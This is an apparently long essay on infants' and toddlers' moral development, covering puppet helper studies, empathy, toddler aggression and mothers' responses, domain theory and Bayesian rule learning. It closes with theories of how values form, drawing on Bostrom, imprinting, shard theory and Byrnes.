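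The ball show has held up better so far. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked more at the puppet that returned the ball than at the one that took it. It gives two possible reasons why this worked when other attempts had failed. The ball may produce a larger effect than the hill or the box, as Margoni and Surian had noted, and looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. Both reasons are plausible, but an infant may look at a puppet for many reasons besides liking it. Also, when puppets helped on some occasions and hindered on others, the infants did not reliably tell them apart.

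In 2010, Hamlin and colleagues had already measured looking time in three-month-olds, who can't reach well. According to the results quoted by Scarf and colleagues, the infants looked at the helper for 13.1 seconds and the hinderer for 6.2. They looked at a neutral block for 12.3 seconds and the hinderer for 2.9, but looked about equally long at the helper (8.6 seconds) and a neutral block (8.2). Hamlin and colleagues inferred that babies learn whom to avoid before they learn whom to approach. Scarf and colleagues suggest that three-month-olds may just care less about bouncing than older infants do.

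In 2025 Alessandra Geraci, Surian, Hamlin and a colleague reported that babies about five days old looked longer at simple films of one shape helping another than at films of one shape getting in another's way. The babies did not show this preference when similar movements involved no social interaction. Babies that young have had very little time to learn what help is, so this finding, if it proves reliable, would be the best evidence for an unlearned ability to tell helping from hindering.

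The newborn finding still needs a good deal of support. The study had only about 90 newborns, and two of its authors have long been involved in this research, so it isn't an independent check on the earlier work. A newborn sees poorly, and any difference in how the shapes move could attract her attention. She may also find one kind of film easier to follow without liking anyone in it. If babies favour help at five days, it is odd that they show no sign of this preference at five to ten months in the hill show. One possible explanation is that looking is a better measure than reaching, which gives the ManyBabies laboratories a good reason to repeat their study with looking time.

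Other laboratories have asked what infants infer about a character from one good or bad act. In Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, infants aged 12 to 24 months watched one character attack another while a third either protected the victim or stood by. One of these characters then divided things equally or unequally. Infants expected protectors and victims to share fairly, but had no particular expectation of bystanders. They expected the attacker to be unfair in the first experiment, with 160 infants, but had no clear expectation of the attacker in the second, with 96.

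These samples are much larger than those in the early hill studies, and the team repeated its own experiment and reported the part that failed. But the infants were at least a year old, and most had probably seen other children grab things and adults step in. They could have learned from this that people who are nasty in one way are often nasty in another.

Taborda-Osorio, Lyons and Cheries (2019), in *Examining Infants’ Individuation of Others by Sociomoral Disposition*, tested whether infants use kindness and unkindness to tell individuals apart, which is closer to the concept of a person. Eleven-month-olds saw a puppet come out from behind a screen and act kindly, and then an identical-looking puppet come out and act unkindly. The infants seemed to infer that there were two puppets. If this is right, infants treat character as part of what makes someone the individual she is, rather than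 as a passing mood. However, the effect appeared mainly when the unkind act came first, and one of the control experiments had only 16 infants, so it would be unwise to rely on the result before other researchers replicate it.

The evidence from one-year-olds is more convincing than the evidence from younger infants. By about twelve months, children seem to distinguish good treatment from bad and to expect some consistency in how people behave. It is uncertain whether six-month-olds do, and the largest attempt to replicate the experiment that first suggested they do has failed.

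### When someone else is upset

Even if every infant chose the helper, we wouldn't know whether they cared about the climber, since they might just like having helpers around. In Hamlin's 2015 experiments, infants who saw the original show watched the climber get pushed down for almost as long as they watched it get pushed up (10.7 and 10.8 seconds on average over the first three shows of each kind), so their looking times are no evidence that its failure troubled them.

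How infants respond to the victim is more relevant to whether they care about others being hurt. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain*, a review, describes an experiment in which ten-month-olds watched one character attack another and then preferred the victim to both the attacker and a neutral object. The review interprets this as early sympathy, which infants apparently feel even for victims who show no distress. Fear of the attacker could explain why the infants preferred the victim to the attacker, but not why they also preferred it to the neutral object. However, they may have preferred the victim because it seemed safe or weak, not because they felt sorry for it.

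Another way to study this is to watch what infants do when somebody near them is hurt. In a 2011 study, Ronit Roth-Hanania, Maayan Davidov and Carolyn Zahn-Waxler followed a few dozen infants from eight to sixteen months of age. They observed how the infants responded when their mother pretended to be hurt, and when another baby was in distress. Some eight-month-olds already looked worried, and some seemed to be trying to find out what was wrong, for example by looking back and forth between the mother's face and the part of her body she was holding. These reactions became somewhat more common with age. Infants rarely tried to comfort anyone in their first year, but did so much more often in their second.

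The psychologist Martin Hoffman developed the older view that infants in their first year can't clearly separate another person's distress from their own. Newborns often cry when they hear another newborn cry, but Hoffman thought that children don't feel real concern for someone else until their second year, when they have a clearer idea of themselves as separate individuals.

The 2011 study counts against the simplest version of this view, because the infants seldom became distressed themselves. If they were merely catching their mother's feeling, we would expect more of them to cry or cling. But an infant can be aroused without being distressed. A baby who stares at her mother with a furrowed brow after a sudden cry may be curious about the sound, or uneasy because the person she depends on is behaving oddly. If infants responded the same way to a stranger, we would have less reason to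 suspect that they were worried about themselves.

We also depend on adults to recognise infants' concern. *Adult Judges Use Heuristics When Categorizing Infants’ Naturally Occurring Responses* reports how adults classified infants' reactions to other people's emotions. They saw helpful or caring behaviour in 46% of reactions to sadness, 14% of reactions to disgust, and 36% of reactions to joy, when nobody needed help. They saw avoidance in 26% of reactions to fear but 8% of reactions to sadness. Infants may really behave differently in these situations, but as the title suggests, adults also use rules of thumb. An observer may describe a pat on a mother's arm as comforting if they know she is crying, and as playful if they know she is laughing. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing observers only the infant, with the sound off, and asking them to guess whether the person out of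 view is hurt, laughing or just talking.

Experiments with toddlers can separate concern from arousal more clearly. In a 2009 experiment by Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello, children of 18 and 25 months saw one adult destroy another's belongings, such as a picture she had drawn. The victim showed no emotion. The children still looked more concerned than children who had seen a similar scene in which nobody lost anything, and were more likely to help her afterwards. They couldn't have caught a feeling from a blank face, so they must have worked out from what had happened that it was bad for her.

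In 2012, Robert Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello studied what two-year-olds want when they see someone in need. They measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult struggled to reach something. The pupils shrank about equally whether the child or somebody else helped, and stayed wider if nobody did. A child who wanted praise, or just wanted to take part, should have been less satisfied when another person helped. The children seem to have wanted the adult to be helped, no matter who did it, which comes close to valuing how someone else fares for its own sake. But they might have wanted the unfinished action to end only because it bothered them.

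A similar experiment might work with eight- to ten-month-olds. Infants could watch two films of a woman crying because she has lost her doll. In one film, someone gives her the doll back and she stops crying. In the other, someone closes a door in front of her so that the infant can no longer hear or see her. An infant bothered by the noise should relax in both films, while one concerned about the woman should relax more when she gets the doll back. The second film would be a fair test only if infants of that age understand that she is still crying behind the door, so researchers would need to check this separately.

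A positive result would show concern for how someone feels, which is one meaning of wellbeing and probably the only one an infant could understand. It wouldn't show that the concern was innate, because by eight months an infant has often been comforted when she cried, and has probably pulled someone's hair and seen that person wince.

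## How children learn what is wrong from examples and from other people's reactions

Most infants hit, bite or kick the people they live with at some point in their second year, often cheerfully. An infant who pulls someone's hair and sees them wince may well do it again. But at about three, children start saying that hitting is wrong because it hurts. Some psychologists think children work this out from what happens between people when someone gets hurt. Others think children infer rules from examples, much as they learn what words mean.

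### Hitting for no apparent reason

In *Infants’ Unprovoked Acts of Force Toward Others*, Dahl (2015) asked whether infants use force even when nothing has frustrated them, since their aggression is commonly explained as an inability to control frustration. As Jarrett (2015) reports in *Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked*, 74 mothers of infants aged 11 to 24 months described a recent time when their child harmed someone. In about three-quarters of their stories, nobody had provoked the child, and the child didn't seem upset.

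Mothers may remember the most puzzling incidents best, so films of ordinary home life are better evidence than their memories. Dahl (2014), in *Mothers' orientations to infants' moral, prudential, and pragmatic transgressions*, describes visits to 26 families in the San Francisco Bay Area. An observer filmed each child for two and a half hours at 14 months, and filmed most of them again at 19 and 24 months. The mother and an older sibling were always there, and the visits included a meal, when conflicts are common.

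The observers recorded 172 acts of harm in 180 hours. All 22 children who had three visits harmed someone at least once, and 18 of them did so on purpose without provocation. An act counted as provoked if someone had hit the child, held her back or refused her something. About 49% of the acts were deliberate and unprovoked, 43% were deliberate and provoked, and the rest were accidents. Children looked or sounded upset during 36% of the provoked acts, but never during the unprovoked ones.

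The table gives the average number of deliberate acts per visit. (Dahl calls the unprovoked figures hourly rates, but they fit the total of 172 only as counts per visit.)

| Age | Unprovoked | Provoked |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 19 months | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 24 months | 1.27 | 1.32 |

Unprovoked acts therefore happened about once every two hours. Dahl calculates that an infant who is awake for ten hours a day would commit about 35 a week, though this may be too high if mealtimes with a sibling involve more conflict than the rest of the day. Hay, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, cite larger samples in which hitting was less common. In a survey of 572 families in Québec, 15% of parents said their 17-month-old hit other people, and fewer than 1% said their child did so often. In five observational studies with 323 toddlers, half hit or pushed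 another child at least once. Parents may not count a friendly whack as hitting, and the toddlers in the observational studies were with other toddlers rather than at home with their families.

Many of the unprovoked acts seemed to be attempts to get attention or see what would happen. In others, a child misjudged her own strength, for example by thumping a dog she apparently meant to stroke. One mother said her 18-month-old daughter would get excited while playing with her parents and suddenly whack them in the face.

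These acts are evidence against a suggestion by the psychologist Paul Bloom, a nativist about morality, that infants mostly hurt others in revenge. But they don't show that infants are indifferent to other people's pain. A girl who slaps her father for fun may not yet know that slaps hurt, and might be sorry if she knew.

Dahl and Martinez, in *Theoretical Implications of a Joint Look at Early Prosocial and Aggressive Tendencies*, point out that helping and hitting both become more common during the first two years. In the second year, children who help more don't hit less, and some studies find that they hit more. A clear tendency for children who help more to hit less appears only later. Dahl and Martinez infer that at first neither behavior is guided by a stable concern for other people's wellbeing. A child whose concern is not yet stable might worry about her crying mother one day and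 bite her the next.

### How mothers respond

*Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) used the same home visits to compare how mothers responded when a child hurt someone, did something dangerous or made a mess (which included other inconveniences, such as playing with something breakable). Mothers stepped in 1,861 times, or about ten times an hour. The table shows what they did and how often the children obeyed.

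| | Hurting someone | Danger to the child | Mess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of situations | 120 | 699 | 1,042 |
| Share of commands that were direct | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother gave in or compromised | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Child obeyed at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

A direct command is "Don't hit your brother", as opposed to "Let's not hit each other". Mothers were also less likely to soothe the child or call her "honey" after she had hurt someone. They were stricter about acts against others even though these could have caused less harm, averaging 2.1 on a five-point scale of potential harm, compared with 2.9 for the dangerous situations.

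Dahl suggests that mothers insist more on this rule partly because they have fewer other ways to enforce it. A gate can keep a toddler off the stairs, but no barrier can stop her from biting the person holding her. A child who falls off the sofa also learns from the fall, whereas a child who bites feels no pain and has to learn from other people's reactions.

A child could learn very little from a single direct command, because one is only about 1.2 times as likely after she has hurt someone as after she has made a mess (0.90 / 0.73). She could learn far more from explanations. When mothers explained why they objected to an act against someone else, they mentioned harm to another person 63% of the time, compared with 1% when they explained their objection to a mess. But they gave explanations in only 41% of all situations, and a 14-month-old would understand few of them.

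A mother's tone of voice may help a child learn what is wrong before the child understands her words. In earlier research that Dahl describes, mothers were most likely to sound stern when infants hurt someone and fearful when the infants were in danger, and often sounded playful or loving about messes. Dahl has also run an experiment in which someone uses different tones of voice to forbid infants to approach the same unfamiliar object. In preliminary results, 24-month-olds obeyed more readily when they heard the tone mothers use about harm.

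The children at home also obeyed more often when they had hurt someone, and Dahl thinks this may be an early sign that they took the rule more seriously. But they may have obeyed more often simply because it was easier. In 33% of these situations, the child had already finished the act when her mother first stepped in, compared with 7% for dangers and 10% for messes. She then only had to avoid hurting someone again, which is easier than climbing down from a sofa or giving up an interesting phone.

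Most of these parents had college degrees, and mothers elsewhere may react differently. Dahl mentions a study of low-income mothers who encouraged toddlers to hit back but didn't encourage unprovoked hitting.

### Would it be all right if the teacher said so?

Constructivists hold that children form moral views by making sense of their dealings with other people, as Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) explain in *Moral Development*. On this account, children are not born with these views, and they do more than copy them from their parents or learn a list of what their parents forbid.

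The psychologists Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and Melanie Killen developed a version of constructivism called social domain theory. They argue that children distinguish moral rules from conventions because breaking a moral rule has different consequences from breaking a convention. If a boy hits a girl at school, she gets hurt whatever the school's rules are. Coming to school in a bathing suit hurts nobody, and it would be fine if the school allowed it. The earlier constructivists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children go through a stage in which they confuse moral rules with conventions.

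Researchers test this by describing an act, such as hitting or wearing the wrong clothes, and asking questions like these:

1. Is it all right to do this?
2. Would it be all right if there were no rule against it?
3. Would it be all right if the teacher said you could?
4. Would it be all right at another school, or in another country?
5. How bad is it, and why?

Kahn and colleagues asked a version of the fourth question about shutting Robovie in the closet. Children who understand the distinction should say that hitting is wrong in every case, and that wearing the clothes is wrong only where a rule forbids it.

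The first signs of this appear around the third birthday, when children tend to say that moral rules apply more widely than conventions. Three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and adults allowed it, and they explain that hitting causes harm. Dahl cites evidence that children think it is worse to hurt someone else than to hurt oneself when the injury is the same, so they aren't just judging by how severe the injury is.

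Children's answers about permission are hard to explain if they have learned only what adults disapprove of, because then an adult's approval should change their minds. But a three-year-old may not believe that a teacher would allow hitting, or may have learned "no hitting" as a rule without exceptions. When she explains that hitting hurts, she may be repeating what her mother has often told her.

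A better test would separate the victim's pain from the adult's reaction. Three-year-olds could watch two videos in which someone strokes an unfamiliar animal's ears. In one, the animal whimpers and nobody comments. In the other, the animal is content, but an adult sternly says no. The experimenter would then ask whether stroking the animal's ears would be all right if an adult said it was. If children judge by the harm, they should still object after the first video but not after the second. If they judge mainly by what adults say, they should answer yes after both.

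Dahl's home visits support the constructivist account better for harm than for conventions. Toddlers had plenty of experience with harm, but conventions came up in only 2% of the situations where mothers stepped in. If these visits were typical, toddlers learn little about conventions from being told off at home, and may have to learn most of the contrast between harm and conventions later, perhaps at nursery school.

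Dahl and Srinivasan point out that theorists who think morality is innate or taught by parents have seldom tried to explain why young people sometimes reject their elders' moral views. Constructivists can explain this more easily, because a child who understands why hitting is wrong can apply the same reason to something her parents accept, such as killing animals for food. Constructivists have said less about how a child gets from particular incidents to a general rule.

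### The size principle

Most people think it is worse to cause harm than to let it happen. Some researchers trace such distinctions to emotional reactions and others to an innate moral grammar, modelled on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that people can instead learn them from examples by using the size principle, which also helps to explain how children learn words. For example, a child who hears "dog" used for three different dogs can conclude that it means dogs rather than animals, even if nobody tells her that a cat isn't a dog.

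Suppose a girl is working out how her parents expect her to behave towards the family cat. One possible rule is that she mustn't hurt it, which covers four kinds of case: hitting the cat, squeezing it, pulling its tail and throwing things at it. A wider rule, that she mustn't let the cat come to harm, covers those four and four more: ignoring its empty bowl, watching her brother pull its tail, leaving it stuck in a cupboard and telling nobody about the thorn in its paw.

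Her parents tell her off three times, once each for hitting, squeezing and tail-pulling. Both rules forbid all three. But if the narrow rule is the right one and her parents' examples are a random sample of what it forbids, each example had a probability of 1/4. Under the wide rule, each had a probability of only 1/8. For three independent examples:

P(examples | narrow) / P(examples | wide) = (1/4)³ / (1/8)³ = 8

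If she thought the two rules equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the narrow one a probability of 8/9, because under the wide rule it would be a bit of a coincidence that none of the examples was a failure to help. If her parents then scold her for ignoring the empty bowl, she has to give up the narrow rule, because it doesn't cover that case.

The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids. In real families they probably aren't, because a parent is much more likely to notice a child squeezing the cat than a child failing to mention a thorn. Suppose parents following the wide rule comment on harmful acts three times as often as on failures to help. Each example then has a 3/4 chance of being a harmful act. Under the narrow rule that chance is 1, so each harmful act favours the narrow rule by only 4 to 3. After three such examples the odds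 are 64 to 27, and the narrow rule has a probability of about 0.70. The girl would need eight examples to become as confident as she was after three in the simpler case. If she doesn't allow for the failures to help that her parents miss, she will settle on the narrow rule too soon.

The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes how Nichols and colleagues tested their account by giving people examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule, then asking whether other cases broke it too. When every example showed a person doing something that caused a bad outcome, people extended the rule to similar actions with similar outcomes. They did not extend it to cases where a person failed to prevent the outcome, as the size principle predicts.

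Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss a finding that the size principle can't fully explain. After a single example of someone deliberately causing the outcome, participants inferred that the rule covered only causing it. But in the case of the cat, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so people must have expected a narrow rule before they saw any example.

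This expectation could be innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people could also learn it, because most of the rules they come across forbid doing something rather than letting it happen. If nine in ten of the rules a person knows are narrow, she might reasonably start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the next one being narrow too. One example would then raise the odds to 18 to 1, a probability of about 0.95. Adults have learned so many rules that their expectations fit either explanation. A more informative test would be whether children who know very few rules already expect narrow ones.

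### Who has to follow the rule?

The best test of this approach with children concerns a different kind of scope, which is the people a rule applies to. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) studied how children learn that some rules apply only to certain groups. For example, only cashiers may take money out of the till.

One explanation is that people automatically assume each group has its own rules. In earlier experiments by other researchers, children heard that imaginary creatures called Hibbles eat red berries and others called Glerks eat purple ones. Most children aged three to twelve said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries, although nobody had mentioned a rule.

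Partington and colleagues propose that people instead judge from the evidence. In a group of twenty Hibbles and twenty Glerks, if a rule applied to everyone, three rule-breakers picked at random might well include a Glerk. If all three are Hibbles, the odds that the rule is for Hibbles alone rather than for everyone increase eightfold, as in the case of the cat. But if we had only looked at Hibbles, we could learn nothing from the absence of Glerks.

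In one study, 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight saw members of one unfamiliar group break a made-up rule, and were asked whether the rule also applied to another group. Adults and children aged seven and eight took the statistical evidence into account. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to both groups whatever the evidence, though their comments suggested that they had noticed some of it. Participants of all ages applied the rule to everyone more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would have.

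These results are evidence against the idea that children automatically assume rules apply only to particular groups, but they also limit what the size principle can explain about early moral learning. Three- and four-year-olds already say that hitting is wrong everywhere. If children can't use statistical evidence about who must follow a rule until they are seven, these younger children didn't reach that view by weighing such evidence. They may instead assume that rules apply to everyone and learn the exceptions later.

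The younger children's answers are also hard to reconcile with social domain theory. If five-year-olds think only moral rules apply everywhere, they should be reluctant to extend a made-up rule to strangers. Perhaps they assumed there was a good reason for the rule, or perhaps they only recognise familiar conventions, such as what to wear to school.

### A rule from a single action

Even younger children seem willing to infer a general rule from a single action that nobody has called right or wrong. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) tested 48 German children aged about three. A woman rummaged in her bag, laughed at what she found, and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a colourful object across the table with a piece of wood. A puppet that had been asleep then moved the object in a different way with the same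 result.

For a third of the children, the woman said "Look!" and showed them what she was doing. For another third, she was a stranger at the next table who ignored them. For the rest, the stranger moved the object by accident and said "Oops!" The researchers counted how many times children objected to what Max did, for example by saying "You should not do it this way!" In a second experiment, they used junk from a rubbish bag, so that the objects themselves wouldn't suggest a proper use.

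Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds infer rules from deliberate actions, even when an adult has done nothing to suggest a rule, and then enforce these rules on others. The comparison with the accident matters because the children had practised correcting Max's mistakes in a warm-up game. If they were correcting him only out of habit, they should have done so equally often in all three groups.

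However, some of the remarks that the researchers counted as objections are weak evidence that the children thought there was a rule. A child who told the adult "He does it differently!" may only have been reporting what she saw, and one who said "Push it with this one!" may have thought that Max was doing it badly, not that he was breaking a rule. Objections that included words such as "should" or "wrong" are stronger evidence.

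If three-year-olds do find rules this easily, they must also have some way of telling which ones matter. Otherwise, pushing a block the wrong way would seem as serious to them as pushing a baby over. Other people's reactions, such as those Dahl recorded, may help children learn which rules are serious more than they help them learn that there are rules. A child who bites her brother hears him scream and her mother shout, while hardly anyone minds how she moves a block.

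### What children need before they can learn this way

In the constructivist account, a child must notice that someone is hurt, connect this with what she did and mind at least a little. The previous section described signs of concern in the second year and perhaps earlier. Connecting the hurt with her own action may be harder, since a toddler who cheerfully slaps her mother may be surprised when her mother cries out.

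The statistical account depends less on feeling, but it requires the child to have more concepts. To compare the two rules about the cat, the girl must already have the concepts of causing harm and letting it happen, and understand how they differ. Nichols, in *Rational rules*, argues that general-purpose learning is enough to acquire important features of moral rules, but such learning can only choose among rules the child can already think of. Fodor raised the same difficulty about concepts. The three-year-olds who corrected Max needed some idea that there is a right way to do things, but they didn't need an idea of harm.

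The size principle also seems to predict that children will learn too narrow a rule about hurting people. All the acts of harm that Dahl recorded involved physical force, such as hitting, biting and kicking. A rule against using force on people covers all of these, but so does a broader rule against harming people, which also covers teasing someone, leaving them out of a game and lying about them. A toddler who relied on examples alone should prefer the narrower rule. Mothers' explanations could correct this, because "That hurt your sister" gives a reason that also applies to teasing.

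But hurting someone isn't quite the same as harming her. To see why a doctor may give someone a painful vaccination but friends shouldn't mock her in secret, a child needs some idea of what is good or bad for a person, apart from how that person feels at the time.

Children might learn part of the concept of wellbeing from moral rules. A girl might bite her brother, break his model aeroplane while he is out and laugh at him behind his back. He screams only at the bite, but if her parents object to all three acts in the same tone, she may start to wonder what the acts have in common. She could then learn that all three are wrong before she understands that they are bad for him.

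## How something learned comes to be valued

A girl could work out that laughing at her brother behind his back is bad for him and still do it. To stop for his sake, she has to care about his wellbeing. Children form concepts of thousands of things in their first few years, but they value very few of those things for their own sake.

### Why not flowerpots?

In a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* about giving values to intelligent machines, Bostrom asks how people acquire theirs. He suggests, as a simplified model, that we begin life with a few simple preferences, such as a dislike of pain, and with dispositions to acquire further ones from experience. He calls the process "associative value accretion".

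Bostrom's main example is love. Someone who loves another person cares a great deal about that person's wellbeing, which requires at least a representation of a person and one of wellbeing. Bostrom says that our DNA doesn't directly code for either. It contains instructions for building a brain that, in a normal human environment, forms both concepts over several years. That brain also forms concepts of flowerpots and corkscrews, so Bostrom infers that people must have some inborn mechanism that makes values form around persons and wellbeing "rather than around other acquired concepts". He adds that nobody understands the details of this mechanism well.

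Bostrom also points out that people can have goals too complicated for a genome to describe. If Harry loves Sally, he cares about a particular woman, and if they had never met he might have loved somebody else. Extra DNA couldn't have described Sally, because none of Harry's ancestors could have known anything about her. His genes could only give him a way of becoming attached to someone.

How children come to value people is easier to explain if they don't learn the concept of a person entirely from scratch. On Spelke's view, infants have core systems for representing agents and social beings, which would give an inborn mechanism something to attach value to from the start. But neither system represents how well anyone's life is going, so we would still need to explain how children come to value wellbeing.

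The mechanism may also not be specific to people. Adults feed, warm and amuse babies, and most objects don't, so a general tendency to value whatever brings good things might be enough. In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow tested one version of this idea on baby rhesus monkeys he had taken from their mothers. Each monkey had two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. For some of the monkeys, only the wire mother gave milk, but even they spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. So food didn't determine what they became attached to, but the comfort of touching something soft may have, and that is also a simple reward.

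Bostrom thinks a machine could likewise understand human values without being motivated by them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20*, doubts that it would be hard to give that motivation to a machine that already understood the values.

### Chicks and newborn babies

Bostrom gives filial imprinting as a simple example of value accretion. Soon after hatching, a chick begins to follow a conspicuous moving object, and within hours it prefers that object to others. The object is usually its mother, but chicks also imprint on people and on red boxes.

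In the 1980s, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn separated two processes in imprinting. They reared chicks in the dark so that they had never seen a hen. These chicks preferred a stuffed jungle fowl to an object covered in jumbled pieces of one. The head and neck seemed to attract them most, and they liked other stuffed animals, including a polecat, about as much as the fowl. They therefore had an inborn bias towards things with a head, but not specifically towards hens.

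The other process is learning about an individual. Johnson and Horn found that chicks with damage to a particular region of the forebrain still approached a stuffed fowl, but didn't learn to recognise the individual fowl they had spent time with. A chick's genes apparently give it a rough bias to attend to the right kind of thing, rather than a description of its mother. Since its mother is usually the only such thing nearby, the chick learns about her.

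In 1991, John Morton and Johnson proposed that human newborns learn about faces in a similar way. They called the inborn bias Conspec and the learning process Conlern. In the experiment they relied on most, babies less than an hour old turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow one with the features scrambled. This tendency faded at four to six weeks, when, they proposed, learning in the cortex takes over. Other researchers have since found that newborns also prefer patterns that aren't faces but have more detail in the upper half. The bias may therefore not be specific to faces, but it could still direct newborns' attention to them, because the top-heavy patterns a newborn sees up close are mostly faces.

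Someone can follow an object with their eyes without valuing it, but there is better evidence of valuing in birds. In 1969, Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese reported that newly hatched chicks and ducklings learned to press a pedal that switched on a flashing light, the kind of object they would imprint on. They did this although the light brought them no food or warmth.

Imprinting is a good model of how a particular individual comes to matter, but it doesn't explain well how that individual's wellbeing comes to matter too. A chick that wants to be near a hen doesn't necessarily care whether the hen is well.

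In 2007, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked several hundred adults about their childhoods and their siblings. The longer younger siblings had lived with an older one as children, the more they did for that sibling and the more willing they were to donate a kidney to them. For older siblings, having seen their mother care for the younger one as a baby mattered more. Lieberman and her colleagues think that people unconsciously use such cues to recognise close relatives. If so, simple cues can identify a particular person whom genes could not specify, and make that person's welfare matter more. However, this was a survey, and people who grow up together have many ordinary reasons to help each other.

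### Can genes find a concept?

Chicks and newborns react to visual patterns, and the nerve cells that carry those patterns are in much the same place in every individual. Concepts have no such fixed location, and the AI researcher Alex Turner bases an argument on this difference in one of the essays in *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022).

Turner compares the problem to one facing an engineer who wants an AI to care about trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree during training, but the engineer can't know in advance which parts of the network will encode it or how, so she can't write a program that detects when the AI is thinking about trees. Turner thinks evolution faced the same difficulty. Genes could wire up a detector for cute faces and connect it to reward, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place. But he doubts they could build a circuit that activates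 whenever someone thinks about death, their family or being cheated.

The concept of a person may always form in roughly the same place relative to other concepts, and genes could use that location to make children care about people. Turner objects that people born blind use the brain's visual areas for other purposes. If caring about people depended on a circuit connected to one particular place, he argues, many blind people would not care about others, but they do. This is a good argument against a fixed location, but not against a more flexible way of searching for the concept.

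One reply is that genes could store a few rough examples and, once the brain has matured, connect a circuit to whichever concept responds to them most. The genes wouldn't need to define a person. Suppose the examples are a face-like pattern, the sound of a voice and a warm touch. A child's concept of a doll might respond to the first, her concept of a radio to the second and her concept of a blanket to the third, but only her concept of a person would respond strongly to all three. The match wouldn't have to be perfect. People disagree about whether the dead become ghosts, but everyone's concept of death includes the fact that a dead lion can't bite.

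Turner accepts that this is possible in principle, but compares it to an engineering idea that sounds plausible but fails when someone tries it. His colleague Quintin Pope adds that people's concepts vary too much for stored examples to work, and that children often have to learn from others that death is bad. If the fear of death were built in, Pope would expect children to feel it as soon as they understood what death is. Turner at first estimated a chance of under 4% that genes can detect thoughts about other people. For the broader claim that genes have access to several such mental events, he later estimated 8% and then 3%. These are his personal estimates and are not based on experiments.

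Another objection is that animals had circuits for hunger, fear and mating long before they had a large cortex. As the newer parts of the brain evolved, they learned to predict signals from these older circuits, so just thinking about a man with a knife can make someone's heart race. Genes could then influence thoughts through the body, without any need to locate the concepts themselves. Turner agrees that something like this happens, but wants evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

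Imprinting is consistent with both views. Turner can say that chicks respond only to sights and sounds, and his opponents can say that a rough inborn detector has trained a more precise learned one, which is all their view requires. They partly disagree about what counts as finding a concept. Another reader suggested that genes could store the face a baby sees most often and link it to reward. Turner agreed that they could, but denied that this would amount to finding the concept of family. The difference may not matter much in the case of a toddler who loves her father.

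### Values from simple rewards

If genes can't link people's values to concepts, something else must. Pope and colleagues think simple inborn rewards are enough. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to see the friend or tell a joke. Similar thoughts then come more easily in similar situations. After many such events, the person has a "shard", the theory's term for a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts.

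A small child might have one shard for juice and another for her friend. When she sees the friend holding a carton of juice, the first shard makes her more likely to grab it, and the second makes her more likely to do something that keeps him smiling. On this theory, her values are all such influences together, with no single goal behind them. She comes to value people and not flowerpots because people smile, talk to her and hug her.

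It is less obvious why she should come to value her friend's happiness and not just his smile. Turner proposes that a reward strengthens whatever the child was thinking at the time, which needn't be what caused the reward. If she was thinking of cheering him up when he smiled, she comes to want to cheer him up, but if she was only thinking of making him smile, she comes to want the smile. The order in which children learn things would then matter a great deal. A four-month-old can't think of cheering anyone up, so rewards could only teach her to value faces, voices and other things she can already represent, and concern for how people feel would have to come later. Infants do seldom comfort anyone before their second year, but that could just as well be because they don't yet know how.

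The theory has more difficulty explaining why such a value lasts. In *Social drives 1*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. In his example, if only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, someone who closed her eyes would feel better and learn not to worry about spiders she can't see. Likewise, if a child's only reward were the sight of a friend's smile, she should learn not to care whether he is happy after he goes home. Yet children do worry about friends who are away. A defender of shard theory could reply that a child who values her friend will keep seeking him out, and so keep renewing the value. This might explain why she goes on caring about a friend she sees every week, but not why she cares about a cousin abroad.

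Researchers have tested only part of this theory. There is good evidence from animals that the brain strengthens behaviour that leads to unexpected reward, and that dopamine is involved. But nobody has followed a child's concern for a friend as it grew out of a series of smiles. A reader who liked the theory asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether the number changes over time. The theory will be hard to test until researchers can answer questions like these.

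### One dropped ice cream

Byrnes, of the Astera Institute, has a more detailed proposal. He posted a version online in 2024, and the latest is a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part with innate functions, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He believes that the learning part holds everything a person understands about the world, as unlabeled patterns. The innate part can't read these patterns, but it controls the rewards. The proposal therefore has to explain how a thought such as "Lena is sad" can produce an innate reaction.

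Suppose Omar, aged four, hears a wail and sees his friend Lena looking at her ice cream on the pavement. According to Byrnes, roughly the following happens in well under a second.

1. Innate detectors in Omar's brainstem respond to a human face and voice. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", which means a member of one's own species. Omar's attention jumps to Lena.
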